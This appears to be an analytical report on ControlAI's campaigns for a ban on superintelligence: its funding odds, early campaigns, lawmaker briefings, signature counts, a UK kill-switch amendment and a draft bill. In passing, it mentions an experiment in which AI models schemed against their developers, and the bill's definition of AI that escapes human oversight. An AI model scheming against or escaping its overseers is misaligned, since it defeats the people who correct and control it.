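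ControlAI expects to grow its base of supporters to 2 million people within a year, from 180,000 email subscribers now. When it asks subscribers to contact a lawmaker, about 2 per cent do. If all 2 million supporters were American and that rate held, 40,000 people would respond to each appeal, or about 75 for every member of Congress. Miotti and colleagues assume only that the rate will not fall tenfold. If it fell by nearly that much, a typical member would hear from fewer than ten people, so they are probably right to consider concentrating on a few states.

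### The 10 per cent estimate

Miotti and colleagues think $50 million a year would give them about a 10 per cent chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence, and $500 million about 30 per cent. They say in a footnote that these numbers come "mostly" from gut feeling. Two of them guessed separately and reached similar figures. One had first tried multiplying the chances of getting past each obstacle, but gave up because the result shrinks whenever someone thinks of another obstacle.

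The footnote lists six obstacles:

1. ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while it grows very fast.
2. Its cautious estimates, such as how many people a dollar of advertising reaches, have to hold.
3. Its methods have to work at the larger scale, and donors have to keep paying if a ban takes more than a year.
4. The issue has to become a top-ten concern in several major countries.
5. Governments that champion a ban have to understand the danger well enough to avoid ineffective measures.
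6. The major powers have to join and enforce the ban, or its members have to be strong enough to deter the rest.

To have a 10 per cent chance of passing all six steps, ControlAI needs an average chance of about 68 per cent at each step, given that it has passed the earlier ones. Even odds at every step would give a total of 1.6 per cent. The last step looks much harder than the first. If ControlAI has a one in five chance of passing it, its chances at the other five must average 87 per cent to keep the total at 10 per cent, which is very optimistic for a group that had fewer than 15 people in 2025.

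The estimates also imply steeply diminishing returns. The first $50 million a year raises the chance by ten percentage points, at $5 million per point, and the next $450 million raises it by another twenty, at $22.5 million per point. Miotti and colleagues say that with the larger budget they would like to fund other organisations with different approaches, which makes sense if their own work yields less per dollar as it grows. The total cost would be higher than either budget, because both are yearly and they expect the campaign to last a few years.

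Readers objected mainly to the precision of the estimates. The original title contained the 10 per cent estimate, and one reader called it clickbait because the post did not explain why the larger budget should give 30 per cent rather than 3 or 0.3. The reader wanted evidence that ControlAI could forecast, such as past annual reports that had accurately predicted costs and results. Others replied that people on that forum often state rough confidence as a percentage, and that skill at forecasting is little evidence of skill at running a non-profit. ControlAI defended its method but changed the title.

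The request for past predictions was the most useful suggestion, because it would help a donor judge the next grant. For a donor who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, $50 million would be cheap even if the chance of success were well below 1 per cent. The same is true of any campaign with a small chance of success, so the donor still has to choose between them.

Another reader asked how well the third, fourth and fifth American hires would do. ControlAI expected them to do at least as well as the earlier ones, because they would have tested materials to use and could point to lawmakers who had already signed. This is plausible for arranging meetings, but the first advocate may have met the most willing members of Congress, leaving new staff to approach the reluctant ones.

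### Why large donors gave so little

The biggest AI safety funders make large grants for work other than public campaigns. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists on its *Support us* page a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That is nearly forty times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. In contrast, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* grant list shows awards of only $100,000 to $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020. Those awards came before the institute's 2023 letter, however, so they are weak evidence of how the foundation viewed public campaigns.

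Da Rui and Fournes blame a common belief in AI safety that winning over the public achieves less than other work, or that nobody could build a strong enough movement in time. Donors also worry about being associated with particular people. One commenter on their post accused Holly Elmore of personal attacks on social media and refused to give to PauseAI US while she was there, or to PauseAI while the two groups shared a name. Another liked her willingness to tell AI company employees that their work is wrong, and was considering a donation.

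American tax law also makes it harder to fund lobbying. Donations to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code are tax-deductible, but the charity can't support candidates and can do only limited lobbying. Many charities choose a fixed formula for the limit, which lets them spend 20 per cent of their first $500,000 on lobbying and smaller shares of anything above that, up to a total of $1 million a year. Only a quarter of the allowance can go on urging the public to contact lawmakers about a bill. An organisation under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Private foundations pay a tax on grants they earmark for lobbying, although they may give general support to a charity that lobbies.

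These rules affect the two main American campaigns differently. ControlAI is a 501(c)(4) in the United States, so its donors can't deduct their gifts. If it were a charity, the formula would limit its lobbying spending to $1 million a year, even on a budget of $50 million. PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), so the commenter who liked Elmore could consider supporting it from a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable gifts that held most of that person's money. The formula suits a group with many volunteers because it limits spending, and volunteers who visit their representatives cost very little.

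Elmore complained in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that many common sources of charitable money exclude her group because it is political. Foundations can lawfully give general support to charities that lobby, so at least some of that exclusion must be the funders' own choice.

Some funders have become more willing to support these campaigns. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, as interested in speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports that the advocacy group Encode received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute and a smaller one from Tallinn's fund, while PauseAI US was still looking for money.

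Much more money could come from the AI companies' success. In September 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two companies' share listings. Anthropic has since gone public, so employees who worry about AI may soon have far more to give.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, have much of their wealth tied to AI. If a pause became likely, AI shares would probably fall, and the campaigns would lose income just as they needed to defend their success. A commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because money for safety is worth less if AI slows down. That may be true of research, but a campaign would still need money to defend the pause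 against companies that wanted to resume.

### The industry's political money

The industry's best-known political fund is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the fund's aim as discouraging politicians from regulating AI.

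By mid-October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, the fund had spent $28.4 million and had more than $20 million left. Together these sums are well below the launch figure, so some of that money may have been pledges that were never paid. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and the fund reported no new donations in the third quarter.

The fund had also bought little influence for its money. It spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The fund even spent $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, whose reporting had helped to stir up OpenAI's staff, but their spending figures come largely from official filings.

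Funds that favour AI safety were spending heavily by then too. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million, and Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian politician who has long worked on AI safety. That donation was five times what PauseAI had spent in its first three years.

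Little of this money is likely to help the campaign for a ban directly. Anthropic builds frontier AI, and a fund it backs can favour regulation without seeking to stop development. The totals also omit the AI companies' own lobbyists, who lobby lawmakers all year and not just at elections. Persistence may matter more than money against those lobbyists, at least in smaller countries. Miotti and colleagues report that ControlAI's one employee in Canada held more meetings with representatives in February 2026 than any other lobbyist or advocate there.

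## ControlAI's first campaigns: the Bletchley summit, the EU AI Act and deepfakes

ControlAI now spends much of its effort telling lawmakers about extinction risk from AI, but it began with three short campaigns between October 2023 and June 2024: one before the Bletchley Park summit, one on the EU AI Act and one on deepfakes. It claims successes in all three. These are the oldest results it can show donors, and enough time has passed to compare its claims with what governments did.

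### Responsible scaling at the Bletchley summit

ControlAI first campaigned against responsible scaling. A company with a responsible scaling policy decides in advance which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, and at what point it would slow down or pause until it has better safeguards. Until it reaches that point, it can keep building more powerful models. Anthropic and ARC Evaluations, an organisation that tests AI models, had proposed such policies. Responsible scaling was on the agenda of the Bletchley summit, and ControlAI wanted governments not to endorse it.

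Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, made ControlAI's case against responsible scaling. They objected mainly to where it put the burden of proof. In most dangerous industries a company has to show that its plans are safe, but under responsible scaling it can carry on until testers show that a model is dangerous. They thought the tests were too weak for this, because nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things a model might do, and that even a good test would not help much if nobody knew how to make a dangerous model safe. They also complained that the policies were voluntary and did not commit companies to any particular response. That last complaint is only partly fair to the idea as the British government understood it, since its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes companies naming beforehand the level of danger at which they would slow or pause.

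Miotti and Wasil proposed replacing responsible scaling with a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any one system. The cap would be 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit that PauseAI proposed a year later. Only a single international laboratory would be allowed to exceed it. Companies would have to prove that large training runs below the cap were safe before starting them.

ControlAI publicised this argument with a truck as well as the blimp. It hired the truck to circle Parliament Square, playing clips of OpenAI's Sam Altman and the researcher Paul Christiano talking about catastrophe. The back of the truck carried a slogan defining responsible scaling as "No checks, No limits, No control". ControlAI did not at first disclose on its website who was behind the campaign, which annoyed some AI safety researchers. It later named Miotti there as director. ControlAI lists eight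 pieces of press and broadcast coverage between 20 and 30 October, including stories in the Guardian, the Sun and the Daily Star.

In some of those headlines, AI had a one in four chance of destroying humanity or civilisation. The number came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Miotti and Wasil reported this correctly. But ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* attributes his personal estimate to all the major AI companies and changes the catastrophe to "wiping out humanity", although a civilisation can collapse without everyone dying.

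Critics also accused ControlAI of misdescribing Anthropic's policy. ControlAI had said that companies could drop their safety commitments if they thought a competitor might beat them. Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its commitments only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Miotti and Wasil could reasonably doubt that a company would judge such an emergency honestly, but ControlAI's wording suggested a much wider exception.

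ControlAI says its campaign made AI a front-page topic in Britain, reversed an endorsement of scaling policies and kept any endorsement of them out of the summit's communiqué. It also lists Sunak's speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk among the campaign's achievements. The press coverage is real, although a summit of world leaders would have put AI in the news anyway.

The claim about the communiqué is literally true, since the Bletchley Declaration does not mention scaling policies. However, it encourages developers to be open about their "plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities", which covers much of what a responsible scaling policy contains.

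The British government continued to support responsible scaling despite ControlAI's campaign. On 27 October, in the middle of the campaign, its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* put responsible capability scaling first among nine non-binding practices for companies. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, then chaired a summit discussion on how developers should scale responsibly. According to the government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the group thought companies were making significant progress on such policies but called them "just the baseline" and no substitute for regulation. The government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) adds that participants welcomed the list of practices and pushed all the leading developers to publish more of these policies.

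An older version of ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* claims more cautiously that ControlAI campaigned successfully against the summit formally approving responsible scaling policies. The summit did not formally approve them, but it is unclear whether governments had ever planned to. ControlAI's best evidence of influence is its report that Sunak refused to use the term when asked about it directly.

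In his speech, Sunak quoted the extinction statement but played down the risk, and his warnings about severe harm were not new. On 19 October, a day before the first story on ControlAI's press list, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he was already asking other countries to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm".

Miotti and Wasil had also said beforehand that an "adequate" result would require everyone attending to acknowledge that continued development posed an extinction risk, and to agree in principle that governments must limit scaling. Neither happened, but some of ControlAI's ideas did come up. One group discussed a possible pause in some areas, and participants suggested that developers might have to prove a model safe before releasing it. They left that suggestion for later summits, and the official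 summaries do not record who made it.

### Foundation models in the EU AI Act

In November 2023 negotiators were finishing the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. ControlAI campaigned to keep the binding rules.

ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* makes two arguments against an exemption. It would have left the most powerful models unregulated, even though their developers cannot predict what the models will be able to do. It would also have made small companies liable for harm caused by a model they had built on but could not inspect. The second argument had nothing to do with extinction, but it was sensible to use it with governments that said they were protecting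 European start-ups.

ControlAI says it drew media and public attention to the exemption and "defeated" it. Its press list contains one item from the campaign, a Euronews article on 29 November about lobbyists threatening the Act. Negotiators reached a deal in early December. The final Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models trained using more than 10^25 operations.

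The side ControlAI supported mostly won, but ControlAI joined late and played a small part. The European Parliament had voted for binding rules on foundation models in June 2023, four months before ControlAI existed. Its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, defended that position against the three governments, and the tiered rules were the compromise. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for rules on general-purpose AI since before ChatGPT. ControlAI does not name any negotiator it persuaded or any government that changed its position because of the campaign. The campaign may have helped keep up the pressure in the last two weeks, but the exemption would probably have failed without it.

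The victory was also modest by ControlAI's own standards, because a month earlier it had wanted a hard limit as well as a legal framework. The Act lets companies train models of any size if they test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. This resembles responsible scaling, except that the duties are legal.

### The campaign to ban deepfakes

From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned on deepfakes. It defined a deepfake as an AI-generated voice, image or video of a person, made without their consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real. People use deepfakes for sexual imagery, fraud and political deception. ControlAI said satire and memes would remain legal.

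Miotti and Wasil (2024) argued in *Combatting deepfakes* that punishing the people who make deepfakes would never be enough. Billions of people can make one, sometimes in under thirty seconds, and nobody can recall software once users have downloaded it. The companies that build the models or rent out the computers are far fewer in number. ControlAI therefore wanted a law that covered everyone in what it called the supply chain.

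| Who | Examples | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | OpenAI, Google, Stability AI | Build models that cannot easily make deepfakes, show that users cannot easily get round the safeguards, and keep illegal images out of training data |
| Model providers | DeepFaceLab, GitHub | Watch for users who try to make deepfakes and cut off their access |
| Compute providers | Amazon, Microsoft, IBM | Take reasonable steps to detect and stop customers who use their computers for deepfakes |
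| Creators | Anyone with access to a model | Face criminal charges, and lawsuits from the people they harm |

Companies would be liable for negligence if they had not taken reasonable steps. Miotti and Wasil compared this to the duty of banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. The proposal would have been hardest on developers who let anyone download a model, because they cannot take the model back or watch how people use it.

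ControlAI aimed its deepfakes campaign at legislators, mostly in Britain. Its *Campaign Statement* invited them to add their names, table a ready-made amendment or sponsor a full bill drafted with parliamentary lawyers. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports 64 supporters from the British legislatures, while the statement lists 63, including the Conservative Danny Kruger and Labour's John McDonnell. ControlAI also wrote a draft bill for the United States and led a coalition, Ban Deepfakes, most of whose members did not work on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, a co-founder of the coalition, reported that several members of the US House of Representatives favoured liability at each stage of production.

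A motion lodged in the Scottish Parliament in February 2024 supported ControlAI by name. Any member can lodge a motion, and motions have no legal force, so this shows only that at least one member was sympathetic.

British law became stricter, but mainly for the people who make deepfakes. In April 2024 the government announced that creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent would become a crime. The bill to do this fell when Sunak called an election the following month. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created the offence, which also covers asking someone else to make the image. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, went beyond image makers with an offence for AI tools made to produce images of child sexual abuse. None of these measures created the general duty on developers and cloud companies that ControlAI had asked for.

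ControlAI may have helped bring about the narrower change. Baroness Owen, who led the effort in the House of Lords to make creating such images a crime, had signed its statement. But politicians had been working on the problem for years. Miotti and Wasil themselves described a 2022 report by the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, and the 2023 Online Safety Act, which had already outlawed sharing the images. Owen and many of the other signatories could well have acted without ControlAI.

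### Why deepfakes, and why it stopped

ControlAI was founded to prevent extinction, but it spent seven months campaigning against deepfake pornography and fraud. Connor Leahy, the chief executive of Conjecture, gave a reason in a January 2024 interview with TIME, *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. He thought nearly everyone could agree that deepfakes were bad, and that politicians who learned to deal with them might have a chance of dealing with AGI. He also thought both problems required governments to regulate the people who build a technology as well as those who misuse it. He called the deepfake law and a cap on computing power "first steps".

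ControlAI had polling to support the choice. Its *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports a YouGov survey from the week before the summit campaign reached its peak, in which 86 per cent of British voters backed a ban on deepfakes and 60 per cent backed an international treaty banning AI smarter than people. Supporting the more popular measure is less risky for a politician.

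The proposed law would also have been useful against extinction risk. A government that made cloud companies check their customers and monitor what those customers did with the companies' computers would have had some of the means to enforce a cap on training. ControlAI did not hide this part of the proposal, but its campaign material presented it only as a way to stop deepfakes.

ControlAI's leaders have since said that they began with short-lived campaigns partly to start bringing in funding, and that they talked about extinction among many other things. They now say they would not repeat some of that work, including the deepfake campaign, because they think organisations worried about extinction should say so directly.

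### The dispute over candour

Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, has accused ControlAI's leaders of being consistently deceptive and of deliberately conflating extinction risk with other issues. He thought the deepfake campaign exaggerated the harm with cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. If extinction were not a concern, he argued, the harms of regulating AI so heavily because of deepfakes would far outweigh the benefits. Another critic was glad that ControlAI had stopped campaigning on deepfakes, because people who care about something else often resort to dishonest scaremongering when they campaign on present-day harms.

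ControlAI chose its statistics for effect. *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) cites a 3,000 per cent rise in deepfake fraud in a year, a figure Miotti and Wasil took from Onfido, which sells identity checks. A percentage that large usually means the starting number was small, and ControlAI did not give that number. This is common in campaigning and does not show bad faith. ControlAI's side replied that the public page was a summary, that the full argument was in the report, and that most people consider non-consensual pornography a serious wrong whatever they think about extinction. It also invited Habryka to make his case about costs and benefits, which it said he had never sent.

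Miotti answered the wider charge by listing occasions when ControlAI's leaders had spoken publicly about extinction. Leahy addressed the House of Lords on it in September 2023 and debated it at the Cambridge Union in October, and Miotti wrote about it in TIME that year. He also said that extinction is on ControlAI's homepage and in the campaign that lawmakers now support. He asked critics for specific examples of deception.

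Miotti's list has no examples between October 2023 and October 2024, so it includes none from the months of the deepfake campaign. Leahy's TIME interview dates from those months. It is better evidence than most of the list because he openly explained at the time why people worried about extinction were campaigning on deepfakes.

The legislators may not have read it. The statement they signed does not mention extinction, superintelligence or AGI, and it is unclear what ControlAI told them in person. They supported a real proposal on its merits, so it would be unfair to say ControlAI tricked them. But the campaign looks bad by the standard its own leaders had set. In an essay in October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour accused others in AI safety of lying about what they believed. They complained that these people privately expected disaster but had "stated different beliefs more saliently",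 which misled everyone else about what needed doing. Two months later ControlAI was asking politicians to sign a statement about deepfakes, and for half a year that was its main demand.

### A Narrow Path

In October 2024 ControlAI returned to extinction risk with *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan by Miotti and others for preventing superintelligence. In the first phase, countries would pass laws to stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. They would also prohibit some steps that might lead to it, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems, and require licences for training powerful models. The second phase would set up international institutions so that the ban did not collapse when countries competed or someone cheated. Researchers would wait until the third phase to try to develop the science needed to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

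Much of this resembles what Miotti and Wasil had proposed before Bletchley, including the limits on computing power and the international institutions. The main change was that ControlAI now asked for an outright ban on superintelligence, lasting twenty years. That figure is a guess about how long the institutions and the science would take, and the plan depends on rival governments keeping to it for that long. Miotti has since said that it is unclear whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, even under good institutions, but that a ban has to come first either way.

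Winning support for the new demand was harder than for a ban on deepfakes, but ControlAI could start with politicians it already knew. That December it began taking its *Campaign Statement* on superintelligence to lawmakers. The statement's supporters include Baroness Kidron, Lord Browne and the Welsh MP Ben Lake, who had all signed the deepfake statement.

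## Briefing lawmakers and drafting bans: ControlAI since December 2024

ControlAI tried its new demand on British lawmakers over the winter of 2024–25, then published its method in March 2025 as *The Direct Institutional Plan* so that others could copy it. The plan has two steps. Campaigners first write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then explain the danger to everyone who plays a part in democratic government, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a public stance on those policies.

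The policies follow *A Narrow Path*. Among other things, they would require a company to show, before running an AI system, that the system would not use a forbidden ability such as hacking. Anyone can follow the plan without ControlAI's permission, but nearly all the known results come from ControlAI's staff.

Miotti and colleagues compare the work to a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many people move from each stage to the next. The table gives the stages and the British figures.

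| Stage | What happens | UK count |
|---|---|---|
| Cold message | Staff write to a lawmaker they have never met, and keep writing. | No published total |
| Briefing | Staff, usually two of them, explain the risk. | 140 first briefings by February 2026, 126 of them with a lawmaker present |
| Signature | Staff ask the lawmaker to support the campaign statement by name. | 125 by 5 May 2026 |
| Public declaration | A lawmaker whom ControlAI has briefed speaks or writes about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. | 21 by April 2026 |
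| Parliamentary action | A lawmaker secures a debate, or proposes an amendment or a bill. | Two Lords debates, one amendment and one bill by September 2026 |

### How a briefing works

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians. At first she looked for lawmakers already interested in AI, but this was slow. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that cold messages worked better than she expected. She keeps emailing people who don't reply, since a busy lawmaker may have missed the first email, and she says nobody has been angry about it. At the end of a meeting she tries to ask for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

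A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks. One staffer told her it was good only for chicken recipes. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency problems, so offices rarely have anyone with time to research AI. This fits ControlAI's belief that lawmakers lack information, although the estimate is García Martínez's own impression from briefing them.

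She opens by handing over the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 and letting the lawmaker read the list of signatories, because she thinks a lawmaker has no reason to believe a stranger who says AI could kill everyone. If the lawmaker suspects the company heads who signed of hyping their own products, she mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and employees who were willing to give up valuable shares to do the same. She then explains why developers cannot easily tell how their own systems work, and describes an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers. Finally, she compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety first.

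Polls and press cuttings help persuade lawmakers that voters care. Some lawmakers raised objections she had not foreseen. One was confident that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, and she suggests asking in reply whether boards always prevent harm. Another interrupted to ask what a single lawmaker could do about the problem, and she now raises practical next steps earlier in the meeting.

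Appealing to famous names makes sense when time is short, but it may produce shallow support. A lawmaker who signs because Hinton is worried could waver after meeting an equally eminent scientist who is not.

### How many sign, and how many go further

By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had briefed supported the campaign. The rate is now about 48.5 per cent, according to the fullest account of it, an assessment co-written in May 2026 by lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community. The assessment is not independent, because some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer and ControlAI commented on the draft. The figure is the share of politicians who signed after a meeting, among those who did not support the campaign before it. It excludes anyone who signed by email, or in person before the meeting started.

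On 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Roughly 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7 per cent, had therefore signed.

The assessment attributes the signatures to more than 160 meetings, but the conversion rate of 48.5 per cent is too low to account for all 125. Even if all 160 meetings had been first briefings of unconvinced lawmakers, they would have produced only about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 lawmakers probably signed without being won over in a meeting. García Martínez offers an explanation in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, and numbers then grew steadily with the briefings. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues,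 who found it easier to join people they trusted.

Andrea Miotti says ControlAI started by contacting all UK lawmakers, about 1,700 people if the devolved legislatures are included. It has briefed just over 150 of them, or about one in eleven. Lawmakers who give 45 minutes to an unknown group are probably more open-minded than those who don't, so there is no reason to expect half of the others to sign as well.

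Many supporters also make no public statement after signing. In April 2026, ControlAI had 120 supporters and counted 21 public declarations, so fewer than one in five supporters had made one, even if each declaration came from a different person. ControlAI counts only declarations made after a briefing, so it doesn't take credit for earlier remarks, but the person might have said the same thing without the briefing.

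The number of signatures casts doubt on García Martínez's claim in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster" in Parliament. It rose from just over 20 in March 2025 to 100 in December, or about nine a month, and then to 125 in May, or about five a month. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125 at the end of July. ControlAI was working more on legislation by then, and the most willing lawmakers had presumably signed already. Some signatories will also have left office. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the May count, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, has announced his retirement from the Lords.

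ControlAI and its allies stress that it began with no contacts in Parliament, which is hard to reconcile with its deepfake campaign, some of whose supporters also signed the new statement. The rate at which it gained signatures depends on the starting date, which is also uncertain. The Torchbearer assessment counts 16 months from December 2024, which gives about 94 signatures a year. García Martínez says she was already briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September 2024, and counting from then gives about 75 a year.

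### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI wrote the statement's three short paragraphs in a way that makes signing fairly easy. In the first, signatories note that scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, so they don't have to estimate the danger themselves. In the second, they welcome specialised AI for science and medicine, and warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they call on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation" of the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing party policy.

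Staffers and MPs who saw the campaign's statement early on told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, though she could easily have followed their advice and weakened the text. When the campaign passed 100 names, MLex's *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* described the demand as draft legislation to regulate frontier AI, not a ban.

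ControlAI uses the signature as a first step. García Martínez says that once parliamentarians understood the issue better, her team could talk to them about prohibition. Some signatories do support a ban. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, Lord Browne calls for Britain to prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. Baroness Berger, another signatory, whom Ahmed describes as leading the campaign, told him that success would mean serious investment in British AI and official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat "with guardrails put in place". Of the two, only Browne shares ControlAI's position, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many lawmakers would vote for a ban.

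### Messages from constituents and volunteer groups

ControlAI's website has a tool that helps people write to their representatives. By January 2026 more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages, or about five each. ControlAI has since updated the total on its American page to more than 195,000.

Few of these messages came from the UK. About a quarter of ControlAI's 200,000 or so email subscribers live there, but the Torchbearer assessment says these UK subscribers had sent only a little over 10,000 emails. It attributes about 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures to those emails, or one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. García Martínez thinks the emails also drew MPs' attention to the issue while she was seeking meetings. If so, the estimate leaves out part of their effect. Still, ControlAI probably overstates the emails' importance when it says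 on its website that lawmakers support the campaign partly because they received "thousands of messages from people like you".

People who want to do more can join a Citizens Chapter, one of the local volunteer groups that ControlAI runs in both countries. Torchbearer trains volunteers with no experience of advocacy to brief lawmakers, but has yet to assess how well they do. Some Americans are already trying to brief lawmakers themselves. In April 2026 Torres published a kit for these meetings, made with resources from ControlAI and PauseAI, that includes a plan for a 30-minute conversation and replies to common objections. The kit attributes some of its advice to "140+ congressional briefings", apparently a mistaken reference to García Martínez's 140 British briefings.

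This part of the plan matters most if ControlAI wants to cover many countries cheaply. Its success in Westminster came from about three full-time advisers who refined their pitch over more than a hundred meetings, but a volunteer who meets one representative a year can't get that much practice.

### Debates in the Lords and the "kill switch"

Signatories began raising the subject in Parliament in the winter of 2025–26. García Martínez reports that MPs used debates and newspaper articles in December to call for a ban. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026.

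Lord Fairfax, a Conservative who had signed the statement, secured the first debate, held on 8 January in Grand Committee, where peers do not vote. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records, he urges ministers to protect humanity from risks "including extinction" and fears there may be only five years to do it. Baroness Cass, another signatory, thought even five years was optimistic, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

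The second debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium. One speaker recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on embryo experiments long before scientists could keep embryos alive that long (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The precedent is useful to campaigners because Britain set a limit on a technology in advance and other countries followed. The parallel is imperfect, though, because far less money depended on the 14-day rule.

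It is reasonable to give ControlAI some credit for the Lords debates, because known supporters led much of the discussion and its staff had spent a year talking to peers about this risk. The Torchbearer assessment says ControlAI "spearheaded" the debates, but only a peer can secure a debate in the Lords, and ControlAI itself describes its role as advising. García Martínez acknowledges other influences, including the visible speed of AI progress and a scandal over AI tools that made sexualised images.

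In the Commons on 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also a signatory, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency and consider superintelligence as a possible cause.

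ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* stresses that superintelligence could be defined in law for the first time, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The power is modest beside ControlAI's main demand, because it would let companies go on building more capable systems and would reach only data centres in Britain. It also depends on a minister acting before the system has spread elsewhere. Sobel accepts that the power has limits. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* (July 2026), he encouraged the Lords to take the amendment forward that autumn, which suggests that the Commons had not adopted it. It is unclear whether the Lords did.

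### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

After giving Downing Street a draft bill to regulate frontier AI, ControlAI drafted one to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI). The *UK ASI Draft Bill* names the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg as one of its drafters. ControlAI published the text on 7 September 2026, and Sobel introduced it in the Commons the next day.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its threat to British security rather than by its intelligence. A system counts if it could seriously damage that security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their American bill also covers AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. A ban based on the British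 definition would be hard to apply in advance, as would any ban on superintelligence alone.

The draft deals with this by restricting three kinds of precursor, each of which someone could observe before superintelligence existed.

| Precursor | What the bill names | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Make designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and, where known, for what |
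| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, all without meaningful human direction | Require developers to take precautions against material improvement, such as filtering training data |
| Accelerants | AI systems that carry out AI research with material autonomy | Ban intentional work on them |

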